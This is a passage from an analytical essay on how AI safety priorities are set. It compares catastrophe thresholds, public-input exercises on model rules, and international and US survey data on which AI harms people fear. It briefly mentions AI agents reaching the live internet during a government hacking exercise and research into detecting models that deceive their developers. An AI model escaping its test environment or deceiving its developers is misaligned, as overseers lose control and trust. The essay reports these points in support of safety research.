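| New York's law | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Thousands of deaths (OpenAI also counts grave injuries) | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands dead or gravely injured | 5% of a country's GDP |
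| Shulman and Thornley | At least 5 billion dead | None |

The lowest and highest of these casualty thresholds differ by a factor of about 100 million. An AI-assisted attack that killed 80 people and injured nobody else would meet California's threshold but not New York's. Ireri and colleagues also consider how quickly the deaths occur. They treat 1,000 deaths spread over a decade as a societal impact of AI and leave them out of the taxonomy because, they argue, slow harms are easier to manage and need different methods. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, though it doesn't make those deaths less important.

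Bostrom accepts that the seriousness of a risk depends on the standard used to judge it. His own definition of existential catastrophe includes not only extinction but also "permanent stagnation," in which humanity survives but never gets close to the greatest technological power it could achieve. Many who dread extinction would not call that a catastrophe, since people could live contentedly for a billion years in such a state.

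Almost anyone would call human extinction a catastrophe. Most of what safety teams prepare for is less severe, so someone has to decide how many deaths make an event a catastrophe, how quickly they must happen, and whether a ruined economy counts.

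## The case for a wider agenda set with public input

Advocates of a wider agenda think too few people set AI safety priorities. In their view, AI safety and AI ethics study overlapping problems, so one field could work on both unfair credit scoring and loss of control. They also think people outside the companies and institutes should help set the priorities. Someone could accept either proposal without the other, since a committee of experts could widen the agenda without consulting the public, and a public vote could narrow it to job loss.

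### How wide the field already is

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that safety research is much broader than its reputation. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers by the time the search closed on 1 November 2023, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

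The 383 papers fall into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group deals with "noise and outliers", such as when an image classifier fails because the photo is blurred or some of its training examples had the wrong labels. The next largest covers poor monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing what happens inside a model. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contains the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete fix.

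Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh infer that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk shuts out researchers who came to the field by another route and misleads the public about what the field does. It may also turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. They still want research on existential risk to continue.

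Some of this breadth comes from how the search was done. "Robust" is an everyday word in machine learning, so searching for it brings in a lot of ordinary work on accuracy. The databases also leave out most preprints and online forums, where much of the work on loss of control appears first. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this gap, which their citation search only partly fills. Their review shows that plenty of published research fits a broad definition of safety, but after three years and many new models, it can't show how the field divides its effort today.

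This is also not quite the breadth that the critics want, because neither discrimination nor job loss is among the eight categories. The research in them includes a great deal on noisy data but very little that would help a market trader get a loan after a credit-scoring model has turned them down.

### Tools that serve both camps

The trader might still benefit from the methods. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing by examining its internal workings. An auditor could use their methods to check whether a lending model is inferring race from postcodes, and a safety team could use similar ones to look for signs that a model is deceiving its developers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make the same point about robustness to attack, which matters for today's systems and for much more powerful ones.

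Oversight and accountability can also serve both camps. Kasirzadeh proposes an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, and independent bodies that audit models and repeat developers' tests. An auditor with access to a model could test it for both racial bias and help with nerve agents, though the two tests would probably involve different staff. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a shared idea that groups understand differently but can cooperate around. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used "safety" for concerns ranging from civil rights and labour disruption to biosecurity.

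Researchers in the two camps share tools but mostly write papers with their own colleagues. Someone also has to apply those tools to a given problem. A team that has spent two years building a deception detector won't find bias in a welfare system whose records it has never seen. And some harms don't come from a flaw that inspecting the model could detect, such as translators losing work because a model translates well.

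A harder disagreement is whether fixes for present systems will help with future ones. Kasirzadeh expects they will, because early aircraft inspections grew into today's airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. The analogy fails if the first major AI failure leaves no chance to learn from it, but smaller failures may come first. Some already have, as when AI agents went onto the live internet during AISI's hacking exercise. A near-miss database should record such incidents.

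### Safety as an investment

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that safety capacity helps countries to develop, whereas some governments think safety rules slow growth and only rich countries can afford them. (The Global Majority is the peoples and countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania.) Kenyans adopted the mobile-money service M-PESA, they write, partly because its security and institutional backing reassured them. As an example of what happens when a project ignores local risks, they cite the nuclear plant at Bataan in the Philippines, which cost the country over $2 billion and never operated.

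Two cases picked to fit the argument can't show that safety spending generally pays, and a payment service can succeed for many reasons. The two figures given for the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021, 10% of GDP and $4.12 billion, can't both be right, because Africa's economies together produce trillions of dollars a year.

A better example is the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which hit more than 20 government agencies and cost the country around 2.4% of its annual GDP. The companies already list hacking as a danger, so defending a Costa Rican ministry serves both the narrow agenda and the wide one. Still, the loss was less than half of Ireri and colleagues' 5% threshold and a tiny fraction of OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds.

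Other authors want different measurements. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, suggests testing models on West Africa's school-leaving exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam, since the usual tests rely heavily on American knowledge. Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, advise researchers in Global Majority countries to study model safety in local languages and AI's effect on informal workers rather than copy existing safety work.

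A workshop at Oxford called for a Global Majority-led review of AI risks, similar to the *International AI Safety Report*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) reports that harms such as biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work are poorly documented in developing countries. That makes it hard for critics to prove that the omitted harms are serious enough to justify funding. It is also a good reason to fund documentation of these harms first, which would cost far less than a new research field.

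### Does a wider agenda lose focus?

A field that tries to address every harm may address all of them badly. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (Key, 2025) describes how hard it would be to unite technical researchers, labour groups and environmental advocates behind one objective. A coalition that asks a government for limits on dangerous models, cleaner data centres and retraining for translators may get only the retraining.

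Kasirzadeh accepts that focus has value, but thinks it backfires when it crowds out other useful research or reduces public trust in the field. Visible near-term benefits could also help justify long-term spending on existential risk. That is plausible, though a government could just as easily accept those benefits and cut the long-term spending.

The objection is much stronger against a team than against a field, because a field can have different specialists for different harms, as a hospital does for cancer and broken legs. But money is limited, so a wider agenda may mean moving people. If an institute moves two of its 20 loss-of-control researchers to medical translation, the loss depends on how much those two were adding. Specialisers themselves argue that extra work achieves more on neglected problems, so the two may achieve more by testing medical translation in a language nobody has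 checked. This holds only if they can do the new work, and they probably couldn't if it were on unemployment.

### What companies have asked the public

AI companies have run several experiments in public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The 1,002 participants voted on one another's suggestions for how a chatbot should behave. They matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the team admitted only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.

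Software divided participants into two groups with differing opinions. The team scored each suggestion by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, and the cut-off was about 0.72. A suggestion that 95% of one group and 40% of the other liked would score 0.38 and fail, even if most participants overall supported it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects one large group from another, but it does little for a small minority spread across both. If 5% of each group rejected a principle and everyone else accepted it, the principle would score about 0.90 and pass easily.

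About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. It also wanted AI that doesn't threaten humanity, though the researchers had supplied an example about that. Participants themselves wrote that AI should never control humans. So at least these Americans, when asked for rules, included both the ethicists' concerns and the safety researchers'.

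Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test, including disability. The two models did about equally well at language and maths, and people who chatted with both noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked possible answers to prompts that the company had chosen. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI notes that this model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so the figure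 may overstate how well the Spec matches the participants' views.

Most of the disagreements were about politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Despite substantial support, OpenAI refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, and it put off a decision on erotica for adults.

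The same participants' responses also went into a successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published some 15,000 criteria for good model answers, many written by the participants themselves. For a question about universal basic income, for example, participants wanted the answer to include evidence from real trials. The team scored several GPT-5 models against these criteria but presented the scores as a diagnostic tool and did not promise to change the models' rules.

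| Decision | Anthropic's 2023 exercise | OpenAI's 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Which topics came up | Participants, after 21 examples from the researchers | OpenAI |
| Which behaviour was best | Participants | Participants |
| Which suggestions became rules | Participants' votes, with a cut-off that researchers set | OpenAI, after internal review |
| Whether to release a dangerous model | Not asked | Not asked |
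| Which harms get researchers and money | Not asked | Not asked |

The last two rows matter most for safety priorities. Huang and colleagues concede that their work left out governance decisions and worry that it could distract from them. Yet participants were told in the instructions that they would play a part in "decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". OpenAI, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used. The main reported result of that exercise was much narrower than this aim, a clearer rule on political writing. Surveys such as Anthropic's Public Record ask people which harms they fear, but nobody has to act on the answers. OpenAI reorganised its Spec in October 2026 and still writes it and sets its boundaries, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports.

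### Should public concern set priorities?

The democratic argument is that AI companies expose billions of people to risks they never agreed to. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the principles for AI should be widely regarded as fair. People who lose a fair vote have more reason to accept the outcome than people who had no say.

People also know things about their own lives that experts don't. Jordan News' *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* reports that machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, confused smallpox with syphilis. A safety team without a Tigrinya speaker probably couldn't have caught this error, which any Tigrinya-speaking nurse could have spotted.

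No one has seen an AI-assisted pandemic. People can judge common harms from experience, but for rare ones they depend on news reports, films and the last explanation they heard. OpenAI's exercise had a milder version of this problem. Participants judged each answer separately, and a single political message written for one voter may look harmless. OpenAI overruled the participants because a million such messages could be a manipulation campaign. The company may well have been right, but it was also deciding which public preferences about its own product to ignore.

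Experts have no more experience of human extinction than the public does, and their estimates of the risk vary enormously. But they can check whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, which a random sample of voters can't. One solution is to ask each group a different question. A town planning flood defences might ask residents whether to protect the hospital or the market first, and ask engineers how often the river will flood. For AI, the public could say how it weighs lost jobs against a small risk of mass death, and specialists could estimate that risk.

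This works well when the engineers roughly agree. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%, choosing which to believe may settle the priorities before the public has said anything. Citizens' assemblies could help, because ordinary people hear from experts who disagree and discuss the evidence over several sessions. Neither company's exercise let participants deliberate together.

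Public input also won't necessarily protect the people critics of the field most want to protect. Wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors happen to few people, so a majority could easily rank them below job loss. Anthropic's own constitution contained four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer countries. The constitution that the American public produced contains no such principle, even though the researchers gave participants an example about respecting non-Western perspectives. A Kenyan using a model trained on it would be subject to rules that only Americans had voted on.

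## How concern differs by country and language

If Kenyans and Americans feared the same things, it would matter less to Kenyans that only Americans had voted on a constitution. Critics of the safety field expect these fears to differ. The critics' argument requires people outside a narrow Western group to fear different harms, not just to worry more or less about the same ones.

It helps to separate the level of concern (how many people worry, and how much) from the kind (which harms they have in mind). Surveys measure the level much better than the kind. If 40% of people worry in each of two countries, people in one may be thinking of layoffs and people in the other of police cameras, and a question about AI in general would not show the difference. In a country where few people worry, those who do may still fear the same harms as people in more anxious neighbouring countries.

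### How many people worry

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares nationally representative samples from 25 countries. The Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

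Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The median is the middle figure when the countries are ranked, so Sweden counts as much as India. The table shows some of the countries with the highest and lowest figures. Its "no answer" column is 100% minus the published answers.

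| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Had heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 47% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% | 45% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 9% | 12% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 53% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% | 36% |
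| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 21% |

South Korea appears to be the least concerned country in the survey because so many Koreans chose the middle answer, that they were equally concerned and excited. The share who were at least as concerned as excited is 77% in South Korea, level with Spain and just above Sweden. By the same measure Canada, at 90%, overtakes the United States. Koreans may be more ambivalent than other people, or just more likely to pick the middle of a scale.

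Missing answers explain some, but not most, of the gap between India and the United States. About a quarter of Indians gave no answer. Excluding them raises the share who were mainly concerned from 19% to about 26%, which is still only half the American level.

Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and the share of its adults who had heard a lot about AI, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Awareness was much less closely related to concern. The correlation between having heard a lot and being mainly concerned, calculated from Pew's published percentages, is only about 0.36. Adults in Japan were the most aware in the survey but fairly relaxed about AI, while Brazilians had heard much less and were nearly as concerned as Americans.

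Pew surveyed 37 countries about AI in 2026. A median of 37% of people were more concerned than excited, and 41% were equally concerned and excited (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). Concern was slightly higher than in 2025, but this could be because Pew surveyed a different set of countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries.

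Levels of concern can also change quickly within one country. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed about there. That 14-point jump is only six points smaller than the gap between Britain and India, so the year of a survey can matter nearly as much as the country.

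### Why polls disagree about the level

In 34 of the 37 countries in Gallup's 2026 survey, more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In Pew's 2025 survey, by contrast, excitement exceeded concern in only two countries, Israel and South Korea.

The Pew and Gallup results can both be right. A nurse who hopes AI will speed up diagnoses but worries about mistakes would probably tell Pew that she is equally concerned and excited. If Gallup asked for her overall feeling, she might well say it was positive. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness are almost equally common worldwide and that the same people often feel both.

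The polls agree more on which countries worry most. Even Gallup's survey found high levels of worry in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

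The British research firm Public First found much the same in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported in June 2026 that just over one in three respondents named AI development among their biggest worries for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

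Brazil is the exception, with the fourth-highest concern among Pew's 25 countries but a place among the four most optimistic of Public First's 15. Pew asked how AI in daily life makes people feel, while Public First asked what AI will do to society, and a Brazilian could easily be nervous about the first and hopeful about the second. The two surveys may also have reached different groups of Brazilians. Either way, how countries rank on "concern about AI" depends partly on the question asked.

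The pattern may have changed considerably since 2021, when Gallup asked people in more than 120 countries, for the World Risk Poll, whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World* reports that 39% of people worldwide said "mostly help" and 28% said "mostly harm", while a third said neither. Views were more positive in the places that led AI development, and the Foundation, a British safety charity, suggested that familiarity might build confidence. Americans have since become very familiar with AI, but they are now among the most worried people in the world.

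The World Risk Poll can't track that change, because it seems to no longer include its question about AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists the question under 2019 and 2021 but not under 2023 or 2025, although a note beside the 2019 version mentions 2023. The poll still has an open question about the greatest risk to people's safety in daily life, but a coder would probably file an answer about losing work to a chatbot under the economy, along with answers about high prices.

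### Differences within countries are larger

National averages also hide differences in opinion. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed about 42,000 answers from 29 countries in the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes around the world ask the same questions. On average, about 60% of adults worried that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. The share ranged from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines.

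Despite this wide range, Bautista and colleagues estimate that differences between countries account for only 5–7% of the variation in attitudes. For yes-or-no answers, the usual formula would give 6% if, in two-thirds of countries, between roughly 49% and 70% of people were worried. Finland and the Philippines are extremes. In a typical country, people disagree with each other nearly as much as they disagree with foreigners, so knowing where someone lives does little to help predict whether they are worried.

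Only India, the Philippines and South Africa represent the world's poorer countries, and no Latin American country took part, so a broader group of countries might differ more. Fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some institutes may have asked their questions before most people had tried a chatbot, which would make countries look more different than they are.

### Which harms people have in mind

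South Korea shows that a country's level of concern about AI is a poor guide to which harms its people worry about. It had the lowest share of mainly concerned people in Pew's 2025 survey. Yet in 2026 it tied with Australia for the highest share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, at 76%, according to TechSpot. Bautista and colleagues found South Koreans unusually comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery. A South Korean may therefore expect AI to reduce jobs, be comfortable with robotic surgery, and tell a pollster that she is equally concerned and excited.

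The Philippines had the highest concern of any country in the International Social Survey Programme about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery, even though Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI. Filipinos can be very worried about losing jobs without being confident that it will happen. When Pew asked them whether AI would mean more or fewer jobs, more answered "not sure" than "fewer".

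In the median country of the 37 Pew surveyed, 46% of people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, 9% expected more and 25% weren't sure. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to add jobs than to cut them, by 27% to 26%. Expecting job losses is common nearly everywhere, but less so in poorer countries, where more people are unsure.

Comparing a wider range of harms requires a survey that lets people name their own. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to an interview during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude conducted 80,508 interviews in 70 languages with people in 159 countries, asking follow-up questions based on their answers. Other versions of Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and one person's answer could count towards several.

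Anthropic makes and sells Claude, and everyone interviewed was already using it. Two-thirds felt positive about AI overall. The interviewer asked about people's hopes first, and then about ways AI could develop that would go against those hopes. Someone who has just described wanting more time with her children will probably think next of what threatens that, and may not mention bioweapons at all.

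People raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common were unreliability, such as invented facts (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Those three led the list in virtually every region. Below them, the regions differ:

- In North America 18% of people worried about governance, meaning weak laws or nobody being liable for harm, and in Oceania 19% did. The figure for all respondents was 15%, and for East Asia 12%.
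- Surveillance and loss of privacy worried 17% of Western Europeans, 13% of all respondents and only 7% of East Asians.
- East Asians worried more about "cognitive atrophy", the loss of skills and thinking ability through reliance on AI. One South Korean wrote, "I got excellent grades using AI's answers, not what I'd actually learned." But the regional difference is small, 18% against 16% worldwide.
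- East Asians were also slightly more likely to fear that AI would take the meaning out of life or creative work (13%, against 12% overall).

The privacy gap is the best evidence here that populations fear different things. Western Europeans raised privacy more than twice as often as East Asians, and with roughly 15,000 interviews in one region and 10,000 in the other, chance can't explain the gap. A two-point difference in concern about cognitive atrophy is much less convincing, since small errors in how Claude sorted the answers could produce it.

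### Fewer fears or different ones?

Anthropic reports that worries in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and South and Central America lean more towards unreliability and jobs. Yet jobs and the economy came up in a smaller share of interviews in Sub-Saharan Africa (18.2%) and Latin America and the Caribbean (18.5%) than in North America (24.6%). Jobs stand out in the poorer regions because people there raised other worries, such as governance and misinformation, even less often.

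Some of this difference arises because far more people in Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia had no concerns at all, which lowers the share of people there who worry about any given harm. Leaving those people out gives a rough idea of which harms worry the rest.

| Region | Had no concerns | Raised jobs or the economy | Raised them, among people with any concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 8% | 24.6% | about 27% |
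| Oceania | 8% | 24.3% | about 26% |
| Western Europe | 9% | 22.5% | about 25% |
| South Asia | 17% | 21.5% | about 26% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 18% | 18.2% | about 22% |
| Central Asia | 17% | 15.9% | about 19% |

Among users who worry about anything, South Asians are about as likely as North Americans to mention jobs, so nearly the whole gap between the two regions disappears. For Sub-Saharan Africa and Central Asia, the gap with North America narrows but remains.

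Claude users in different regions mostly fear the same harms to different degrees, with privacy and governance as the clearest exceptions. This suggests that a list of harms from a panel in Lagos or Delhi would overlap with one from a panel in Chicago. This overlap doesn't help the companies much, because unreliability and job loss, which were near the top everywhere, are mostly outside their safety policies.

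None of these shares measures how common a fear is among the general public. The 24.6% of North American Claude users who brought up jobs can't be compared with the 64% in Anthropic's survey of the American public, which had respondents choose from a fixed list.

### Catastrophe

Few people in the interviews raised the harms that the two camps in the safety dispute care about most. 6.7% raised existential risk, a category that included uncontrollable AI as well as extinction, and 5% raised bias and discrimination.

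The figure for fear of catastrophe could be higher, depending on which answers count. Anthropic's category for malicious use (13%) includes both bioweapons and email scams. Its category for autonomy includes answers about AI making decisions without oversight, some of which a safety researcher might well call loss of control. In the Public First poll, loss of human control was among the most common fears, alongside job losses and misuse, and many people described AI "taking control". GZERO Media reports those fears for all 15 countries together, so we can't tell from its report whether Nigerians and Canadians share them.

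Anthropic found that people in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and South and Central America gave existential risk relatively little weight. They were also less likely to raise most other concerns. Anthropic's categories are too broad to show whether people in these regions feared a pandemic or a cyberattack less than Americans did.

Research on public attitudes has largely overlooked the most extreme AI scenarios. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found artificial general intelligence almost absent from them. Coverage of countries was also uneven, with 28.3% of the studies dealing with the United States, 8.4% with China and 5.6% with India. About one in ten compared several countries. Pew's 2025 survey, the Public First poll and the 29-country analysis by Bautista and colleagues all exclude China, so they don't show whether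 the more than one billion people there fear the same AI harms as people elsewhere.

### Country or language?

People in English-speaking countries seem to be especially wary of AI. According to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, the others are close behind the United States in their scepticism. In Pew's 2025 figures, 49% of Australians, 45% of Canadians and 39% of Britons were mainly concerned. Perhaps English speakers read the same alarming articles, or perhaps the English wording of the question leads people to answer more negatively.

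But English is also an official language in Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria and India, where between 19% and 31% were mainly concerned. Italians, Brazilians and Greeks, who speak three different languages, were about as concerned as Americans. Spain, Argentina and Mexico, which share Spanish, were within four points of one another (39%, 39% and 35%), but so were Poland and France, which each speak a different language.

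Comparing countries can't isolate the effect of language, because countries differ in many other ways. Australians and Nigerians, for example, differ in income, labour law, newspaper coverage of AI, and how likely they are to use AI at work. Pew's survey methods also varied by country. It interviewed people in person in ten countries, all middle-income except Israel, and by telephone in 13, all rich. In the other two, Australia and the United States, it relied heavily on online panels, and these countries had two of the three highest levels of concern. People may be more candid in a web form than with an interviewer, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Italy was just as worried and Pew surveyed it by phone.

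Comparing language groups within one country would remove some of the differences between countries. Switzerland and Canada are possible cases, since both took part in the International Social Survey Programme. German- and French-speaking Swiss live under the same national laws, though they read different newspapers. In Kenya, people who choose to answer in English rather than Swahili probably have more schooling on average, which might explain any difference between the two groups' answers.

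The best test of whether language itself affects concern would be to interview bilingual people in a randomly chosen one of their two languages. If bilingual Kenyans interviewed in English worried more than those interviewed in their other language, the difference could be attributed to the language. Anthropic's interviews could support a weaker comparison, for example between Spanish speakers in Spain, Mexico and the United States, but the company reports its results by region, not by interview language.

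Translation can change both the level and the kind of concern that a poll records. In English, a "concerned" person may be mildly uneasy or very upset. A translator has to pick a word, and fewer people will agree with a stronger one. The Spanish *seguridad* and the German *Sicherheit* each cover both "safety" and "security", so a Spanish speaker asked about AI safety may think of hackers first. The description of AI also matters. The World Risk Poll described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". Interviewers told anyone who asked what this meant to go by their own understanding, so one person might have pictured a humanoid robot and another the software that approves loans.

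Using AI to run the survey could also skew the results. Chatbots tend to work less well in languages with little training data, as shown by the translation errors Orembo describes. If Claude asked duller follow-up questions in Hausa than in English, or missed some worries in the answers, Hausa speakers would appear to have fewer concerns. This could explain part of the low concern in Sub-Saharan Africa, though many people there may have chosen to answer in English or French.

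### Opinions about something unfamiliar

In Kenya, 49% of adults told Pew they had heard nothing about AI, but only 9% gave no answer when asked how its growing use made them feel. At least 40% of Kenyan adults therefore seem to have said how they felt about AI without having heard of it. In Indonesia the share is at least 38%. These respondents may have been guessing from the wording of the question, being polite to the interviewer, or thinking of technology in general. In the United States only 5% had heard nothing about AI, so the American and Kenyan figures measure rather different things.

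People's ratings of their own understanding of AI may not be comparable across countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the people in a global study didn't feel they understood AI or how it is used. People in advanced economies rated their AI literacy lower than people in emerging ones did, the opposite of what Pew's awareness figures would suggest. One possible reason is that people judge themselves against those around them. A Danish office worker whose colleagues all use AI may give themselves a lower rating than a Kenyan student who is the first in her family to try it.

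The Claude interviews have the opposite weakness. None of the participants were new to AI, and only about 2,000 lived in Sub-Saharan Africa. These included entrepreneurs in Nigeria, Uganda and Cameroon, who had good reason to see AI as an opportunity. A market trader without internet access couldn't take part. If Pew had interviewed her at home, she might have said she had never heard of AI, even if her bank had used it to reject her loan application.

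## How concern differs by education, income, gender and occupation

People within one country disagree about AI nearly as much as people in different countries do, and class may be part of the reason. If graduates and people who left school at 18 fear different harms, an AI safety field staffed by graduates could overlook harms at home as well as abroad.

Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans, whom the polling company YouGov recruited from its online panel in late 2025, is large enough to compare many groups. Overall, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (relying on AI so much that people can no longer think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation. None of the other 17 harms worried a majority. More people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue", although every harm worried at least a quarter of Americans.

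Job loss was the top fear in every state and in both main parties, at 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. But Anthropic counted even slight unease as worry, which may hide a bigger disagreement. If 65% of nurses were terrified and 65% of bankers were slightly uneasy, the two groups would get the same score. Anthropic says that people disagreed mainly in how intensely they felt. The gap between the parties was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans gave the stronger answer that the risks of AI were "very serious". YouGov asked a different question almost a year later, so Anthropic's low threshold probably explains only part of the difference. The low threshold could also be hiding class differences.

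### Why graduates fear job loss more but AI less

In Anthropic's survey, worry about job loss was nearly 10 points more common among Americans with postgraduate degrees than among people who never went to college. But when pollsters ask about AI in general, less educated people are usually warier. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports this pattern from Pew's 25-country survey. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) gives the American figures, along with the same people's separate ratings of AI's risks and benefits.

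| Education | More concerned than excited | Rate benefits high | Rate risks high | Not sure about risks | Rate risks high, leaving out "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 43% | 33% | 61% | 5% | about 65% |
| College degree | 46% | 32% | 62% | 5% | about 65% |
| Some college | 53% | 23% | 60% | 9% | about 67% |
| High school or less | 54% | 20% | 51% | 17% | about 62% |

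The least educated group was the most concerned on balance but the least likely to rate the risks as high. Most of that difference comes from people who weren't sure how to rate the risks. Among those who gave a rating, the four education groups were within about five points of one another.

The difference in perceived benefits mostly remains after the same correction. Less educated Americans therefore seem to see less benefit in AI than graduates do, rather than more danger, so the danger weighs more heavily when pollsters ask them to compare concern with excitement. A biologist who hopes AI will cure cancer but fears it will take her job might answer "equally concerned and excited" and still count as worried about job loss in Anthropic's survey.

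"Don't know" answers may also exaggerate the education gap on job loss. Anthropic calculates percentages from a total that includes people who gave that answer or skipped the question, which has the same effect as counting them as not worried. If people with less education were more often unsure, as they were in Pew's survey, excluding these respondents would narrow the 10-point gap. Anthropic could test this by recalculating the percentages without them.

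Another possible explanation is that graduates have more reason to fear for their own jobs. Anthropic favours this one because AI can already do more of what graduates do at work, and there is British evidence for it. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) surveyed 2,000 members of the UK public in April 2026, including 1,215 workers. Among graduate workers, 45% worried that AI would replace them, compared with 34% of other workers. About 5% of each group didn't know, so uncertainty can't explain this gap. Graduates were also more likely to think AI could already do at least some of their work as well as they could (49% compared with 33%).

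Worry about the wider economic impact of job losses, however, did not vary by education. One would expect this if graduates were thinking about their own tasks. Anthropic asked people to flag harms that concerned them personally, so some of its respondents may have had their own jobs in mind too.

Graduates use AI more than other people, but that can't explain why they worry more about jobs, because frequent users worry less. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day feared job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Differences in use might help explain why less educated people are warier of AI in general. Kennedy and colleagues found that 62% of Americans who rarely interacted with AI were mainly concerned about it, compared with 42% of those who did so several times a day. That 20-point gap is nearly twice the gap between the most and least educated.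 Comparing people with different levels of education who use AI equally often would show how much of the education gap remains, but not whether using AI reduces concern or concerned people avoid AI.

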